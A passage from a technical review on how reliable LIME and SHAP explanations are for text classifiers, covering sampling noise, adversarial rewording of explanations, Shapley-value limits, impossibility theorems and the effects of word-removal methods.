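Ribeiro and colleagues wrote that LIME is "fairly robust to sampling noise" because it weights its samples. Later researchers tested this by running LIME more than once on the same input. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) records how often each feature ranks among the top few across runs, and separates this sampling variation from LIME's sensitivity to settings such as the number of samples. *OptiLIME* (2020) identifies the random sampling step as the main source of the instability.

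The most direct evidence on text comes from Burger, Chen and Le's *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (2023). They trained three language-model classifiers (BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT) on three tasks with texts of different lengths: judging film reviews (230 tokens on average), matching symptom descriptions to a diagnosis (29 tokens), and detecting gender bias in sentences (11 tokens).

They first varied the number of samples from 1,000 to 7,000 and compared each explanation with the one from 5,000 samples. Average similarity was 84.0% for the symptom descriptions, 82.0% for the short sentences and 71.5% for the film reviews. These figures include runs with far fewer samples than the default, so they probably overstate the instability an ordinary user would see.

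A second measurement reran LIME on the unchanged text with the same number of samples. For the film reviews, with 4,500 samples, 82% to 83% of the top five words stayed in the top five, depending on the classifier, so on average nearly one of the five words changed between runs. The order of the words was less stable. The average rank correlation was between 0.48 and 0.66, where 1 means an identical order and negative correlations counted as zero.

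These results do not contradict those of Mardaoui and Garreau, who used simple models and short texts and looked at scores rather than ranks. The seven-word review has only 127 possible shortened texts, and each should appear about 20 times or more among 5,000 samples, so two runs will give nearly the same scores. A text with 200 distinct words has about 10⁶⁰ possible shortened texts, so two runs will have hardly any in common.

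A rough calculation suggests why length matters. Suppose the surrogate's prediction typically differs from the model's output by 0.10, and its errors are unrelated to which words are absent. By the usual formula for regression error, each score then has a standard error of about 0.004 at the default settings, almost regardless of length. But if the scores add up to 0.5, the average score is 0.025 in a text with 20 distinct words and only 0.0025 in a text with 200, which is smaller than the standard error. A few decisive words would still stand out in the longer text, but the order of the others would be largely due to chance.

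Showing only the top words makes the noise more visible to the reader. If five words are highlighted and the fifth and sixth words score 0.021 and 0.020, a tiny change in either score can replace one with the other. The reader would need to see the scores of both words to know that they are practically tied.

Taking more samples reduces the noise, but only with the square root of their number, so halving it requires four times as many. That may be acceptable for a small classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues could explain a prediction from 1,000 decision trees on a laptop in under three seconds, using 5,000 samples. It's harder for a large model, since every sample requires another run.

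### Small changes of wording

Burger and colleagues also tested whether small changes to a text could alter its explanation. Their algorithm, XAIFooler, replaces words with near-synonyms and keeps the replacements that change LIME's ranking most. It must preserve the predicted category and stay close to the original meaning, and it may not replace any of the top-ranked words. It can change at most 10% of the words, or three words in a short text.

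In one example, the model predicted peptic ulcers from a patient's description of a rash and joint pain. XAIFooler changed "gets" to "becomes" and "regularly" to "consistently". The prediction stayed the same, but "joint" fell from third to eleventh place in the explanation.

One such example could be sampling noise, so the comparison with unchanged texts is essential. The table gives the share of top words that stayed at the top, with the range across the three classifiers. For the "random replacement" column, the researchers chose both the words to replace and their near-synonyms at random.

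| Texts | Top words compared | Text unchanged | Random replacement | XAIFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 5 | 82–83% | 78–84% | 72–75% |
| Symptom descriptions | 3 | 76–88% | 77–85% | 67–74% |
| Short sentences | 2 | 87–93% | 72–79% | 71–78% |

For the film reviews, random word replacement changed the top words barely more than rerunning LIME did. XAIFooler removed about another 10 percentage points. The larger changes in the short sentences are less surprising, because three replacements change more than a quarter of an 11-token sentence.

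XAIFooler searches for the most damaging wording, so its results show how far someone could manipulate an explanation, not how much an ordinary edit would change it. Its word replacements also made the texts less natural. For film reviews, they roughly doubled perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. An attack on a classifier succeeds when the predicted category changes, but *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods* (2025) notes that people attacking an explanation must decide for themselves when it has changed "enough", so any reported success rate depends on that decision.

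A shift in scores between wordings is also weaker evidence against LIME than a shift between runs. The model has not changed when only the random draw differs, so the shift must come from LIME. But if the wording changes, the model may rely on different words even if it predicts the same category, and a faithful explanation should then change too. The experiment cannot separate this effect from shifts caused by LIME's sampling.

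Burger and colleagues acknowledge some limits. They used TextExplainer, a version of LIME from the ELI5 software library, mostly with its default settings. They did not test sample sizes far above 5,000, and they do not establish what causes the instability. They also criticise earlier work on text for using only 500 samples, which they found greatly exaggerates the instability.

### Variants built for stability

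Some variants reduce the noise by changing how many samples LIME takes or by avoiding random samples. *S-LIME* (2021) uses a statistical test to decide how many perturbed copies are needed for repeated runs to agree, but this takes much more computing time. DLIME replaces the random copies with real examples from the training data that resemble the input. It gives the same answer every time, but *OptiLIME* warns that the explanation may fit the model badly where training examples are scarce. DLIME also needs access to the training data, which someone using another company's model rarely has.

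Another approach is to choose a bandwidth that balances stability against closeness to the model. *S-LIME* objects that this doesn't make the scores more stable at any given bandwidth. The approach also leaves open the question raised by the word "came", because a bandwidth that produces repeatable scores may not be the one that answers the reader's question.

*GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) changes how LIME draws its samples. Tan and colleagues tested the original method on 100 photographs, each divided into regions that serve as the words, and ran it with ten random seeds. Even with more than 2,000 samples, the overlap between the top 20 regions was about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, meaning two runs shared about 11 of the 20. They attribute this to how LIME weights its samples. At the default setting for images, a picture missing a single region has a weight of about one ten-millionth,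 so nearly all the samples have almost no effect. Their binomial version therefore builds the weights into the sampling and draws mostly pictures that are close to the original.

This diagnosis does not apply to LIME's default settings for text, where a sample missing half its words still has a weight of 0.50. However, Tan and colleagues tested the binomial version on 100 film reviews and found it more stable than LIME at every kernel width (the counterpart of the bandwidth). The difference in stability was largest at small widths, where their explanation applies best.

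Some of the gain on photographs may also be an artefact. The binomial version scored an overlap of 0.998 at the smallest width with 1,024 samples. By the paper's formula, the chance of deleting any given region at that width is about one in nine million, so nearly every sample would be an unaltered photograph. Runs on such samples can easily agree while providing almost no information about the model. Consistent with this, the overlap fell to 0.661 at the largest width, where the samples differ more.

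A second version of GLIME, which adds small random changes to the picture, kept an overlap of about 0.91 at every width, so the objection does not apply to it. But this approach has no direct equivalent for whole words, which are either present or absent. Tan and colleagues also asked people to rate explanations of photographs, in two tests with ten participants each. The ratings favoured GLIME, but they measured how intuitive or helpful the explanations seemed, not whether people became better at accepting correct predictions and rejecting incorrect ones.

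ALIME changes how LIME measures the distance between each sample and the original. It trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses inputs into short lists of numbers, and gives more weight to samples whose compressed form is closer to that of the original. For text, this measure could in principle treat removing "not" as a bigger change than removing "the". In the comparison by Tan and colleagues, which used photographs, ALIME was more stable than LIME but less stable than the GLIME version that adds small random changes. *Using Decision Tree as Local Interpretable Model in Autoencoder-based LIME* (2022) keeps the autoencoder but replaces the linear surrogate with a decision tree, which can represent combinations of features. On two of its three sets of medical records, the tree matched the model slightly less well than the linear surrogate (0.789 versus 0.794, and 0.92 versus 0.93).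 Neither paper's results show how these methods perform on long texts.

The survey *Which LIME should I trust?* sorts the problems that variants address into five kinds: locality, fidelity to the model, interpretability, stability and efficiency. It warns that solving one can worsen another, as when a method uses extra computation to improve stability. A developer can easily get stable scores by fixing the random seed, so that LIME draws the same 5,000 texts every time, but this hides the uncertainty from the reader without reducing it. Running LIME several times with different seeds and showing the range of each score takes more computation, but it lets the reader see which words keep their rank.

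## What a Shapley value says about a word, and what it leaves out

LIME's scores depend on a bandwidth that nobody has a principled way to choose, whereas SHAP doesn't use one. Lundberg and Lee proved that once a user has decided how to measure a model's output when some words are missing, only one way of dividing that output among the words meets three conditions that most people would accept. Each word's share is its Shapley value, which accurately describes an average of the model's behaviour over many shortened texts. Readers can easily mistake it for something else, such as the effect of deleting the word.

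### The definition

A coalition is the set of words kept in a shortened text. A value function, written *v*, turns the model's output on each coalition into one number, usually the probability of a category. If *N* is the set of all *n* words, the Shapley value of word *i* is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

The bracket is the change in output when word *i* is added to coalition *S*. The fraction in front is the chance that exactly the words in *S* come before word *i* in a random ordering. So the formula is equivalent to putting the words back into an empty text one at a time in random order, each in its original place, and averaging the change that word *i* makes over all possible orders.

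Suppose a classifier gives these probabilities that a review is positive: 0.5 for an empty text, 0.4 for "not", 0.9 for "good" and 0.1 for "not good". Adding "good" first raises the output from 0.5 to 0.9, a change of +0.4. Adding it after "not" lowers the output from 0.4 to 0.1, a change of −0.3. The average of the two changes, +0.05, is the Shapley value of "good". For "not", the two changes are −0.1 and −0.8, which average −0.45.

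Game theorists usually characterise the Shapley value by four axioms. For words, they mean:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to the output on the full text minus the output on the empty text. In the example, −0.45 and +0.05 add up to −0.40, which is 0.1 minus 0.5.
- Symmetry: two words get the same score if they have the same effect on every coalition.
- Null player: a word that never changes the output, whichever other words are present, gets zero.
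- Additivity: if a classifier's output is the sum of two other outputs, each word's score is the sum of its scores for those two.

Lundberg and Lee use a slightly different set of conditions. Their "local accuracy" corresponds to efficiency, and "missingness" means that features absent from the input get no credit. Their third condition, "consistency", requires that if the model changes so that a word's effect grows or stays the same in every coalition, the word's score must not fall. LIME's default weights do not produce Shapley values, so by Lundberg and Lee's proof LIME must break local accuracy, consistency or both.

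The null player axiom gives a score of zero to any word that never changes the output, but a word can also score zero because its effects cancel out. If the classifier gave "not good" a probability of 0 instead of 0.1, the two changes for "good" would be +0.4 and −0.4, and its score would be zero. Deleting "good" from "not good" would still raise the output from 0 to 0.4. Efficiency also requires SHAP to divide the whole output among individual words, even when part of it comes from a combination of words.

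The scores are unique only for a given value function. A classifier needs some input in place of the missing words, and different choices give different Shapley values. SHAP's text software hides the missing tokens, which raises the separate question of how models respond to damaged sentences.

### KernelSHAP's regression

Calculating a Shapley value from the definition requires the model's output on every coalition. KernelSHAP, the model-agnostic version of SHAP, gets the same values from a weighted regression much like LIME's. It fits an additive surrogate, with one coefficient per word and no penalty on large coefficients, and gives a coalition *z* that keeps |*z*| of the *n* words the weight

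$$\pi(z)=\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|z|}\,|z|\,(n-|z|)}$$

The weight is infinite for the empty text and the full text. As *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains, KernelSHAP therefore treats these two cases as constraints. The surrogate must match the model exactly on both, which guarantees efficiency. Lundberg and Lee proved that fitting the regression to all coalitions gives the exact Shapley values.

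For a seven-word review, LIME and SHAP divide their total weight as follows. LIME's figures combine its default weights with how often it samples each number of missing words.

| Words missing | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 32% | 27% | 21% | 13% | 6% | 2% |
| KernelSHAP | 24% | 14% | 12% | 12% | 14% | 24% |

LIME gives most of its weight to texts that keep more than half the words. KernelSHAP's weights are symmetric, so the single word "superb" gets the same weight as the whole review without "superb". Both methods explain a single prediction, but only LIME is meant to describe how the model behaves near the original text.

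A 20-word text has 1,048,576 coalitions, so a classifier that processes a thousand texts per second would need about 17 minutes to run them all. A 200-word text has about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰, which is too many to run. KernelSHAP therefore runs only a sample of the coalitions, and its scores vary with the sample, as LIME's do.

*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) measured how quickly the rankings settle on ten short texts and two types of question. It compared rankings from smaller samples with each method's own ranking from 1,024 coalitions. KernelSHAP's rank correlations were 0.67 and 0.63 with 128 coalitions, and 0.84 and 0.81 with 512. LIME's were slightly lower with 512, at 0.79 and 0.78. The rankings from 1,024 coalitions are themselves estimates, so these figures measure how stable the scores are, not how close they are to the exact values.

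### Owen values and grouped words

For longer texts, SHAP can arrange the words in a tree. The tree might split a review into two halves, each half into phrases, and each phrase into words. SHAP divides credit between the two halves as if they were two players, then divides each half's share among its parts, and so on down the tree. When it divides credit within one half, it keeps or hides the other half as a block, so it tests far fewer coalitions.

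The scores are called Owen values, or Winter values when groups contain smaller groups. According to SHAP's documentation, the number of runs needed for exact values grows with the square of the number of inputs if the tree is balanced. For 200 words, that is on the order of 40,000 runs instead of 10⁶⁰.

Grouping words also suits language. SHAP's *Partition explainer* notes that the method often assigns credit to a whole group when it has a limited number of runs, and that this is sensible for text, where a continuous passage can be a natural unit. If "not" and "good" form a group in the earlier example, the phrase gets −0.40, which is much easier to interpret than −0.45 for one word and +0.05 for the other.

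But Owen values measure something different from ordinary Shapley values, and they depend on the tree. Suppose a review contains "superb", "excellent" and "brilliant", and any one of them is enough to raise a classifier's output from 0 to 1. By symmetry, each has a Shapley value of one third. If the tree groups "superb" with "excellent" because they are in the same sentence, that pair and "brilliant" each get half the credit. The pair then splits its half, so "superb" and "excellent" score 0.25 each, while "brilliant" scores 0.5. "Brilliant" now seems twice as important as either of the other words, although the model treats all three alike.

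The grouped scores equal the Shapley values for linear models, and SHAP's *Simple California Demo 2.0* describes them as a good estimate of the Shapley values in a house-price example with eight inputs. That example is weak evidence about prose, where the grouping tree may separate a negation from the word it negates.

### The same score for opposite rules

An interaction occurs when the combined effect of several words differs from the sum of their separate effects. Shapley values divide interactions among the words, so a reader can no longer see them. The table compares two simple rules with the "not good" example.

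| | Either word is enough (OR) | Both words are required (AND) | "not" and "good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output with neither word | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Output with the first word only | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Output with the second word only | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Output with both words | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Shapley value of the first word | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.45 |
| Shapley value of the second word | 0.5 | 0.5 | +0.05 |
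| Change if the second word is deleted | 0 | −1 | +0.3 |

The scores are the same for the first two rules, but deleting a word has no effect under one and reverses the decision under the other. In the last column, "good" has a positive score even though deleting it makes the output more positive.

Suppose a classifier marks a patient's message as urgent, and the explanation gives "fever" and "rash" 0.5 each. The doctor knows that the rash is an old scar. If either word is enough for the label, "fever" still supports it and she can accept it. If the model requires both, the label is no longer supported and she should reconsider it. She understands the medicine and the scores are exact, but she can't tell from them which case applies. The simulated users in the LIME paper corrected for untrustworthy words by subtracting their scores. Here, subtraction would leave 0.5 in both cases, while the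 model's actual output without "rash" would be 1 if either word is enough and 0 if both are required.

LIME's surrogate is also a sum of separate contributions, so it has the same limitation. For Mardaoui and Garreau's decision tree, the Shapley values are two thirds for "food" and one sixth each for "about" and "everything". These values are close to LIME's scores and just as easy to misread.

None of this makes the Shapley value wrong, because an average over coalitions can be correct without describing every case. But the effect of deleting only word *i* from the full text is one case, with a weight of 1/*n* in the average. That weight is 1/2 in the two-word examples and 1/200 in a 200-word text, where the rest of the score depends on how the model treats texts that are missing other words as well.

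### An impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this problem occurs more generally. They considered users who see only the attribution scores for one input and must decide between two hypotheses about the model's behaviour near that input, such as whether the output rises or falls when a particular feature increases.

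The theorem applies to methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the model's output minus its average output on a set of baseline inputs. A method is linear, in the paper's sense, if it scores each feature on its own whenever the model is a sum of functions of single features. SHAP meets both conditions, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up a model's sensitivity to each feature along a path from a baseline to the input.

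Two further assumptions concern the data and the model. Some baseline inputs must lie outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, and the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside the neighbourhood with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of moderate size usually meet the second assumption. A class of only linear models does not, and most attribution methods describe linear models correctly.

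Under these conditions, any rule for choosing between the two hypotheses from the scores satisfies

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

Specificity is the rule's chance of accepting the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is its chance of rejecting it when the second is true. Each is the worst case over all the models that fit the relevant hypothesis. No rule based on the scores can guarantee a better combination of the two than guessing. Flipping a coin, for example, gets 0.5 on both.

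The proof relies on changing the model far from the input. Take a model with one feature. The feature's score is the model's output at the input minus its average output over the baseline. Suppose two models both return 0.5 at the input and average 0.3 over the baseline, so the score is 0.2 in both. One can be rising at the input and the other falling, as long as their behaviour elsewhere gives the same average. For models with many features, linearity reduces the problem to this case. Bilodeau and colleagues show that any score is compatible with any behaviour near the input, so a reader cannot infer that behaviour from the score alone.

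They apply the theorem to three tasks. The first is telling whether an output is sensitive to small changes in a feature. The second is recourse, which means advising someone whether to increase or decrease a feature to get a better result. The third is identifying spurious features, such as a watermark on an X-ray that should not affect a diagnosis. They also give a real example of the inference they object to, in which researchers studying eligibility rules for cancer trials took Shapley values close to zero to mean that the corresponding rules had no effect on patients' survival.

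The theorem doesn't cover LIME because LIME isn't complete. Bilodeau and colleagues class it with local methods, which use only small changes around an input. Their experiments used five tabular and three image datasets, with ten neural networks for each. In almost every case, SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing on recourse and on detecting spurious features. LIME and two gradient-based methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

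That comparison does not show that LIME is better than SHAP for text. The version of LIME in these experiments made small random changes to numbers, so it was local, unlike LIME with its default settings for text.

The theorem also does not directly apply to SHAP on text. Its proof assumes continuous inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues remark that it would extend to discrete inputs with more than a few possible values, but a word that is either kept or removed has only two. The two rules in the table still show the same kind of failure, because a word can score 0.5 whether deleting it changes nothing or reverses the decision.

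Defenders of SHAP can object that the theorem concerns the worst cases in a very broad class of models, and that training may produce models that behave more regularly. Bilodeau and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not rule this out. They respond with the experiments and a result about averages. For a simple family of one-variable polynomials, the sign of the score gives the wrong direction between 25% and 50% of the time. Neither response involves a language model, so it is unclear how often the problem would mislead someone reading an explanation of a text classifier.

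### Irrelevant features and unstable rankings

Other critics have used small examples that can be solved exactly. According to Bilodeau and colleagues, *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) gives simple cases in which SHAP values disagree with human intuition. Intuition is a weak standard for judging a method meant to describe a model, because the model itself may be unintuitive. The criticism matters more for trust, since readers who interpret the scores intuitively will draw the wrong conclusions.

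Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) made the stronger criticism that SHAP can rank features in the wrong order of importance even for functions whose inputs and outputs are all true or false. Such functions are simple enough that we can determine exactly which inputs matter, so neither sampling nor a vague definition of importance can explain the error.

Bilodeau and colleagues also cite two papers showing that one version of SHAP can give large scores to irrelevant features. This version, which is the one in Lundberg and Lee's formal definition, replaces missing features with what the remaining ones suggest about them. Suppose a classifier returns 0.9 for reviews with the word "superb" and 0.5 for all others, and ignores the word "acting". If 10% of all reviews contain "superb" but 50% of those with "acting" do, the expected output is 0.54 when nothing is known and 0.70 when only "acting" is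 known. "Superb" then gets a score of 0.28, and "acting" gets 0.08 because it is informative about the output, even though it has no influence on it.

KernelSHAP normally avoids this by filling in missing features from a fixed reference, without regard to the remaining features. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that filling them in this way assumes that features are independent. The words in a sentence clearly depend on one another.

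*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) argues more broadly that no ranking of correlated features can be at once faithful to the model, stable when the model is retrained, and complete. "Complete" here means that the ranking orders every pair of features, which is unrelated to completeness in Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem.

When two features carry nearly the same information, training can produce two almost equally good models that each rely more on a different one of the two. A ranking that is faithful to each model must then change between them, so it cannot also be stable. The only way to avoid this conflict is to leave the two features unranked. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the scores of at least 25 models and reporting ties. They also report that rankings were unstable in 68% of 77 public datasets.

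This claim is narrower than the paper's title suggests. It concerns the overall importance of features across sets of equally good models, not the explanation of one output from one model. For a fixed model, text and value function, the exact Shapley values do not change, and Caraker and colleagues agree that SHAP calculates them correctly. The result would matter to a company that retrains its review classifier every month and finds that "excellent" has overtaken "superb" as the most important word.

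Three independent researchers wrote the paper, and it is unclear whether it has been peer reviewed. They checked their proofs with Lean, a program that verifies each logical step, but Lean cannot show that the proofs' assumptions hold for a particular model. They also wrongly say the earlier theorem shows that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, when SHAP has both properties. The core argument is simple and doesn't depend on the rest of the paper, but the more detailed claims need independent review.

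### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question first and then running the model on the inputs that would answer it. Deleting "good" from a review and running the model again shows whether the word affects the label. Running the model with both of two words, with each one alone and with neither shows whether either word is enough. These four runs separate the two rules that Shapley values cannot distinguish.

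They also prove that enough queries can reliably identify a spurious feature if the model's output cannot change too abruptly. In their example, about 20,000 runs would detect whether a model is sensitive to changes in ten pixels, with no false alarms and a success rate above 90%. In the worst case, the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features, so this approach works best for narrow questions.

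Direct queries can also mislead if they are too simple. When either of two words is enough to trigger a label, deleting each one separately suggests that neither matters. The Shapley value avoids this error by averaging over coalitions. Delaunay's study, described below, included texts with two or three planted words, any of which was enough to trigger a label. KernelSHAP ranked the planted words above all the others every time. With two planted words, they filled 71% of the top two places when words were ranked by deleting them one at a time, and 89% with LIME. With three, they filled 64% of the top three places with deletion and 57% with LIME.

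### Scores for combinations of words

Another reply is to give combinations their own scores. For two words *i* and *j*, the Shapley interaction index averages this difference over the possible sets *S* of other words:

$$v(S\cup\{i,j\})-v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S\cup\{j\})+v(S)$$

A negative index means that the words partly duplicate each other, and it is −1 when either word is enough. A positive index means that they do more together than separately, and it is +1 when both are required. For "not good", the index is −0.7, which makes the negation visible.

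*PE* (2024) develops a related approach for text, hierarchical attribution, which groups words into larger and larger clusters and scores each one. A reader can then see a score for "not good" as well as separate scores for "not" and "good".

A 200-word text has 19,900 pairs of words and more than 1.3 million triples, too many to measure separately with a large model and far too many to read. Researchers developed SPEX and ProxySPEX to find the important interactions in long inputs without testing every combination. These methods rely on only a few combinations having much effect. If many do, an accurate explanation will be long, no matter how efficient the method is.

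### A test with planted logic gates

Delaunay tested whether interaction scores can recover a known rule. He used "System 1" decision models, which are language models that return probabilities for a fixed set of options instead of writing an answer. The first such model, Jev, appeared in September 2026. Because these models answer in a single step, the faster ones process 512 coalitions in 1.3 to 3.2 seconds.

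Each model received a routine medical note and instructions that contained a planted rule. The rule might tell the model to label the note "immediate" if it contained either "velvet" or "cobalt", or only if it contained both. These words have no medical meaning, so the rule was the only reason for them to affect the label. The analysis covered four models with 0.8 to 9 billion parameters and included only cases in which the model followed the rule.

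To find the rule, Delaunay took the highest-scoring words, ran the model on every combination of them (at most 64), and calculated the interaction indices. An explanation succeeded if it picked out the planted words and showed the correct sign, negative for OR and positive for AND. He did this with probabilities and again with log-odds (the logit scale), log(*p*/(1−*p*)).

| Planted rule | Cases | Recovered with probabilities | Recovered with log-odds |
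|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two words | 28 | 82.1% | 100.0% |
| Any of three words | 28 | 57.1% | 89.3% |
| Both of two words | 26 | 100.0% | 92.0% |

Delaunay attributes the improvement on OR rules to saturation. When one planted word has already pushed the probability close to 1, another can barely raise it further. In his illustration, removing one of two warning signs from a note lowers the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8, a large loss of evidence, but lowers the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943. Using log-odds requires no extra model runs. SHAP already offers it as an option, and its documentation describes log-odds as "more naturally additive".

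Log-odds did slightly worse on AND rules because they magnify small, unimportant differences between probabilities near zero. Neither scale is best for every rule, and someone explaining an unfamiliar model does not know in advance which kind of rule it uses.

The scale can even determine whether two words interact. Suppose a model's log-odds are −4 with neither word, 2 with either one and 8 with both. Each word adds 6, so there is no interaction on this scale. As probabilities, these values are about 0.02, 0.88 and 0.9997, which look much like an OR rule and have an interaction of −0.74. Both descriptions are correct, so an explanation that reports interactions has to state which scale it uses.

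The study also shows why a quick check of word pairs can fail. Delaunay tried a simpler measure that deletes two words from the full text, separately and together. For the three-word rule, it recovered only 3.6% of cases on either scale, because the remaining third word still triggered the label.

The interaction methods did well, but under favourable conditions. The planted words were few and decisive, the notes were short, and the search covered only words that already had high individual scores. In a longer text, a word like "good" in "not good", with a score of +0.05, could easily score too low to be included. The samples were also so small that one case changes the OR results by 3.6 percentage points. Natural language rarely follows rules this clean, and nobody in the study used the recovered rules to decide whether to trust a prediction.

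## What a model does when words are removed

Anyone who runs LIME or SHAP on text must decide how to represent a missing word. No option is neutral, because deleting the word leaves a different sentence, and a placeholder symbol is itself an input that can affect the output.

### Four ways to remove "not"

Suppose a classifier gives a probability of 0.85 that "The plot is not dull" is favourable. The table shows invented outputs for four ways of removing "not".

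| Method | What the classifier receives | Output | Fall in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | The plot is dull | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| Mask symbol (■) | The plot is ■ dull | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Padding symbol (□) | The plot is □ dull | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Likely words | The plot is very / rather / never dull | 0.32 on average | 0.53 |

LIME deletes words by default. Deleting "not" here leaves an ordinary sentence with the opposite meaning, so the fall of 0.75 is clearly how much lower the classifier's score would have been if the reviewer had left the word out. But deleting "dull" leaves "The plot is not", which hardly any reviewer would write.

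A mask symbol can take the place of the removed word. This tests how much the output depends on which word stood in that position. Models such as BERT are familiar with the symbol because they learn to guess the words it hides early in their training. Most large language models learn to predict the next token instead, and may never have encountered a mask symbol. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) nevertheless recommends masking for these models, as a way to cancel a word's meaning without creating unfamiliar input. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, report that masking makes them produce degenerate outputs, so a developer would need to check the symbol on the model in question.

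*Tracing the Evidence* (2026) replaces removed words in a question with padding, the filler that software normally adds to short texts so that all texts in a batch have equal length. Padding is out of place in the middle of a sentence unless the software also blocks the model's other positions from drawing information from it. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) applies this kind of block, called attention masking, to the original words instead of deleting them, because deletion would shift the position of every later word.

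The last method uses a language model to predict which words could fill the gap. If the model assigns a probability of 40% to "very" and 30% each to "rather" and "never", and the classifier returns 0.05, 0.15 and 0.85 for the three sentences, the weighted average is 0.32. The score then compares the classifier's output for the actual sentence with this average, which is the output expected given only the remaining words.

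These choices also matter outside invented examples. *Reliability-Aware Multimodal Sentiment Prediction Under Local Modality Missingness* (2026) compared deleting an utterance's most influential word with blanking it out after the model had encoded the sentence. The two methods agreed only weakly on how much the word affected the class probability, partly because the encoded neighbours of a blanked word still carry information about it. *Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (2026) measured how much two texts together reveal about a third, beyond what they reveal separately. Switching from omission to attention masking reversed the sign of this measure in 59% of 325 cases.

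### The off-distribution argument

An off-distribution input is one unlike those in a model's training data. Critics of removal-based explanations argue as follows:

1. Many perturbed texts are unlike the model's training texts.
2. A model can behave differently on such texts from how it behaves on real ones.
3. LIME and SHAP scores average over the model's behaviour on perturbed texts.
4. The scores may therefore fail to describe how the model treats real text.

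The first premise is well supported for long texts, since LIME's average sample lacks about half of the distinct words. It is weaker for short texts, where deleting words may still leave a normal sentence. The third premise follows from how both methods calculate their scores. The second needs evidence, and the seriousness of the conclusion depends on how much the model's behaviour differs.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) acknowledge in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that if a particular model's confidence drops after a replacement, the replacement caused the drop. The score correctly reports what that model does, however odd the text. They object that people take the score to show what the model learned about a word from its data, and they call an explanation that conveys other information "socially misaligned".

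They illustrate this with a BERT model trained to judge the sentiment of single words from a dictionary. Removing the only word leaves a lone mask symbol, so every explanation compares the model's output on a word with its output on that symbol. The symbol never occurs in the dictionary, so the model's output on it depends largely on the initial random weights and training settings. Suppose two models both return 0.95 for "superb", but one returns 0.50 for the mask and the other 0.90. The explanation then gives "superb" a score of 0.45 for the first model and 0.05 for the second, although both models return the same output for the word.

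More generally, a model's behaviour on unnatural perturbations can make an explanation misleading even when the method has calculated every score correctly.

### Confident answers to nonsense

Early evidence for the second premise came from input reduction, a procedure used in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018). They repeatedly removed the least important word from a text for as long as the model's prediction stayed the same. They measured a word's importance by how much removing it would lower the model's confidence, and estimated that drop from gradients. The words left at the end should have been the ones that mattered to the prediction.

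They tried this on three tasks: answering questions about a paragraph, judging how a second sentence relates to a first, and answering questions about a photograph. They shortened only the question or the second sentence. On average, 2.3, 1.5 and 2.3 words remained for the three tasks, in that order. In one case, "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" shrank to "did". The model still gave the correct answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

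Crowd workers could not do the same. The researchers took 200 correctly answered examples from each task and showed the originals to one group and the reduced versions to another. People's F1 score fell from 80.6 to 31.7 on questions about paragraphs, and their accuracy fell from 76.1% to 40.6% on questions about photographs. Other workers showed little preference between the reduced texts and texts cut to the same length by random deletion.

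One example suggests that removing a word can sometimes expose a model's fault. The model was asked "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" about a paragraph that said where two football teams had practised. Removing "Broncos" first left it unclear which team the question meant, yet the model's confidence hardly changed. Feng and colleagues point out that a low importance score for "Broncos" accurately describes a faulty model. But other faults appear only after several words have been removed, and scores can change abruptly during the process. In another question, removing a single unimportant word changed "advertisement" from the most important word to the least important.

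The researchers attribute the results to overconfidence. Training rewards models for confident answers to sensible inputs but doesn't teach them to be unsure about nonsense. When the researchers trained the models further to be uncertain about reduced texts, accuracy on ordinary texts barely changed, and the average length of a reduced question about a paragraph rose from 2.3 words to 5.0.

Input reduction searches for fragments that preserve a prediction, so it can show that a model gives confident answers to nonsense, but it doesn't measure how often LIME's random samples produce such answers. The intact paragraph also helped the model, since a passage that mentions only one use of Astor's money may lead to the right answer with almost any question.

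### Random removal and retraining

Hase and colleagues trained BERT and RoBERTa classifiers, with ten random seeds each, on film-review sentiment and on the relation between two sentences. They then removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens in five ways: deleting them, replacing them with a mask symbol, masking attention to them, setting their embeddings to zero, and averaging over likely replacement words. They removed the same tokens with each method, so any difference in accuracy came from the method.

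The mask symbol and attention masking preserved accuracy best. On film reviews, deletion was up to 4.7 percentage points worse than the best method with RoBERTa, and zero vectors were up to 10.5 points worse with BERT. Surprisingly, averaging over likely words, which produces the most natural text, was regularly more than 10 points worse.

The researchers treat lower accuracy as a sign that an input is further from the training data. This inference is doubtful when the removed words are replaced with likely ones. "The plot is very dull" is a familiar kind of sentence, but a classifier that correctly calls it unfavourable will be marked wrong if the original was "The plot is not dull".

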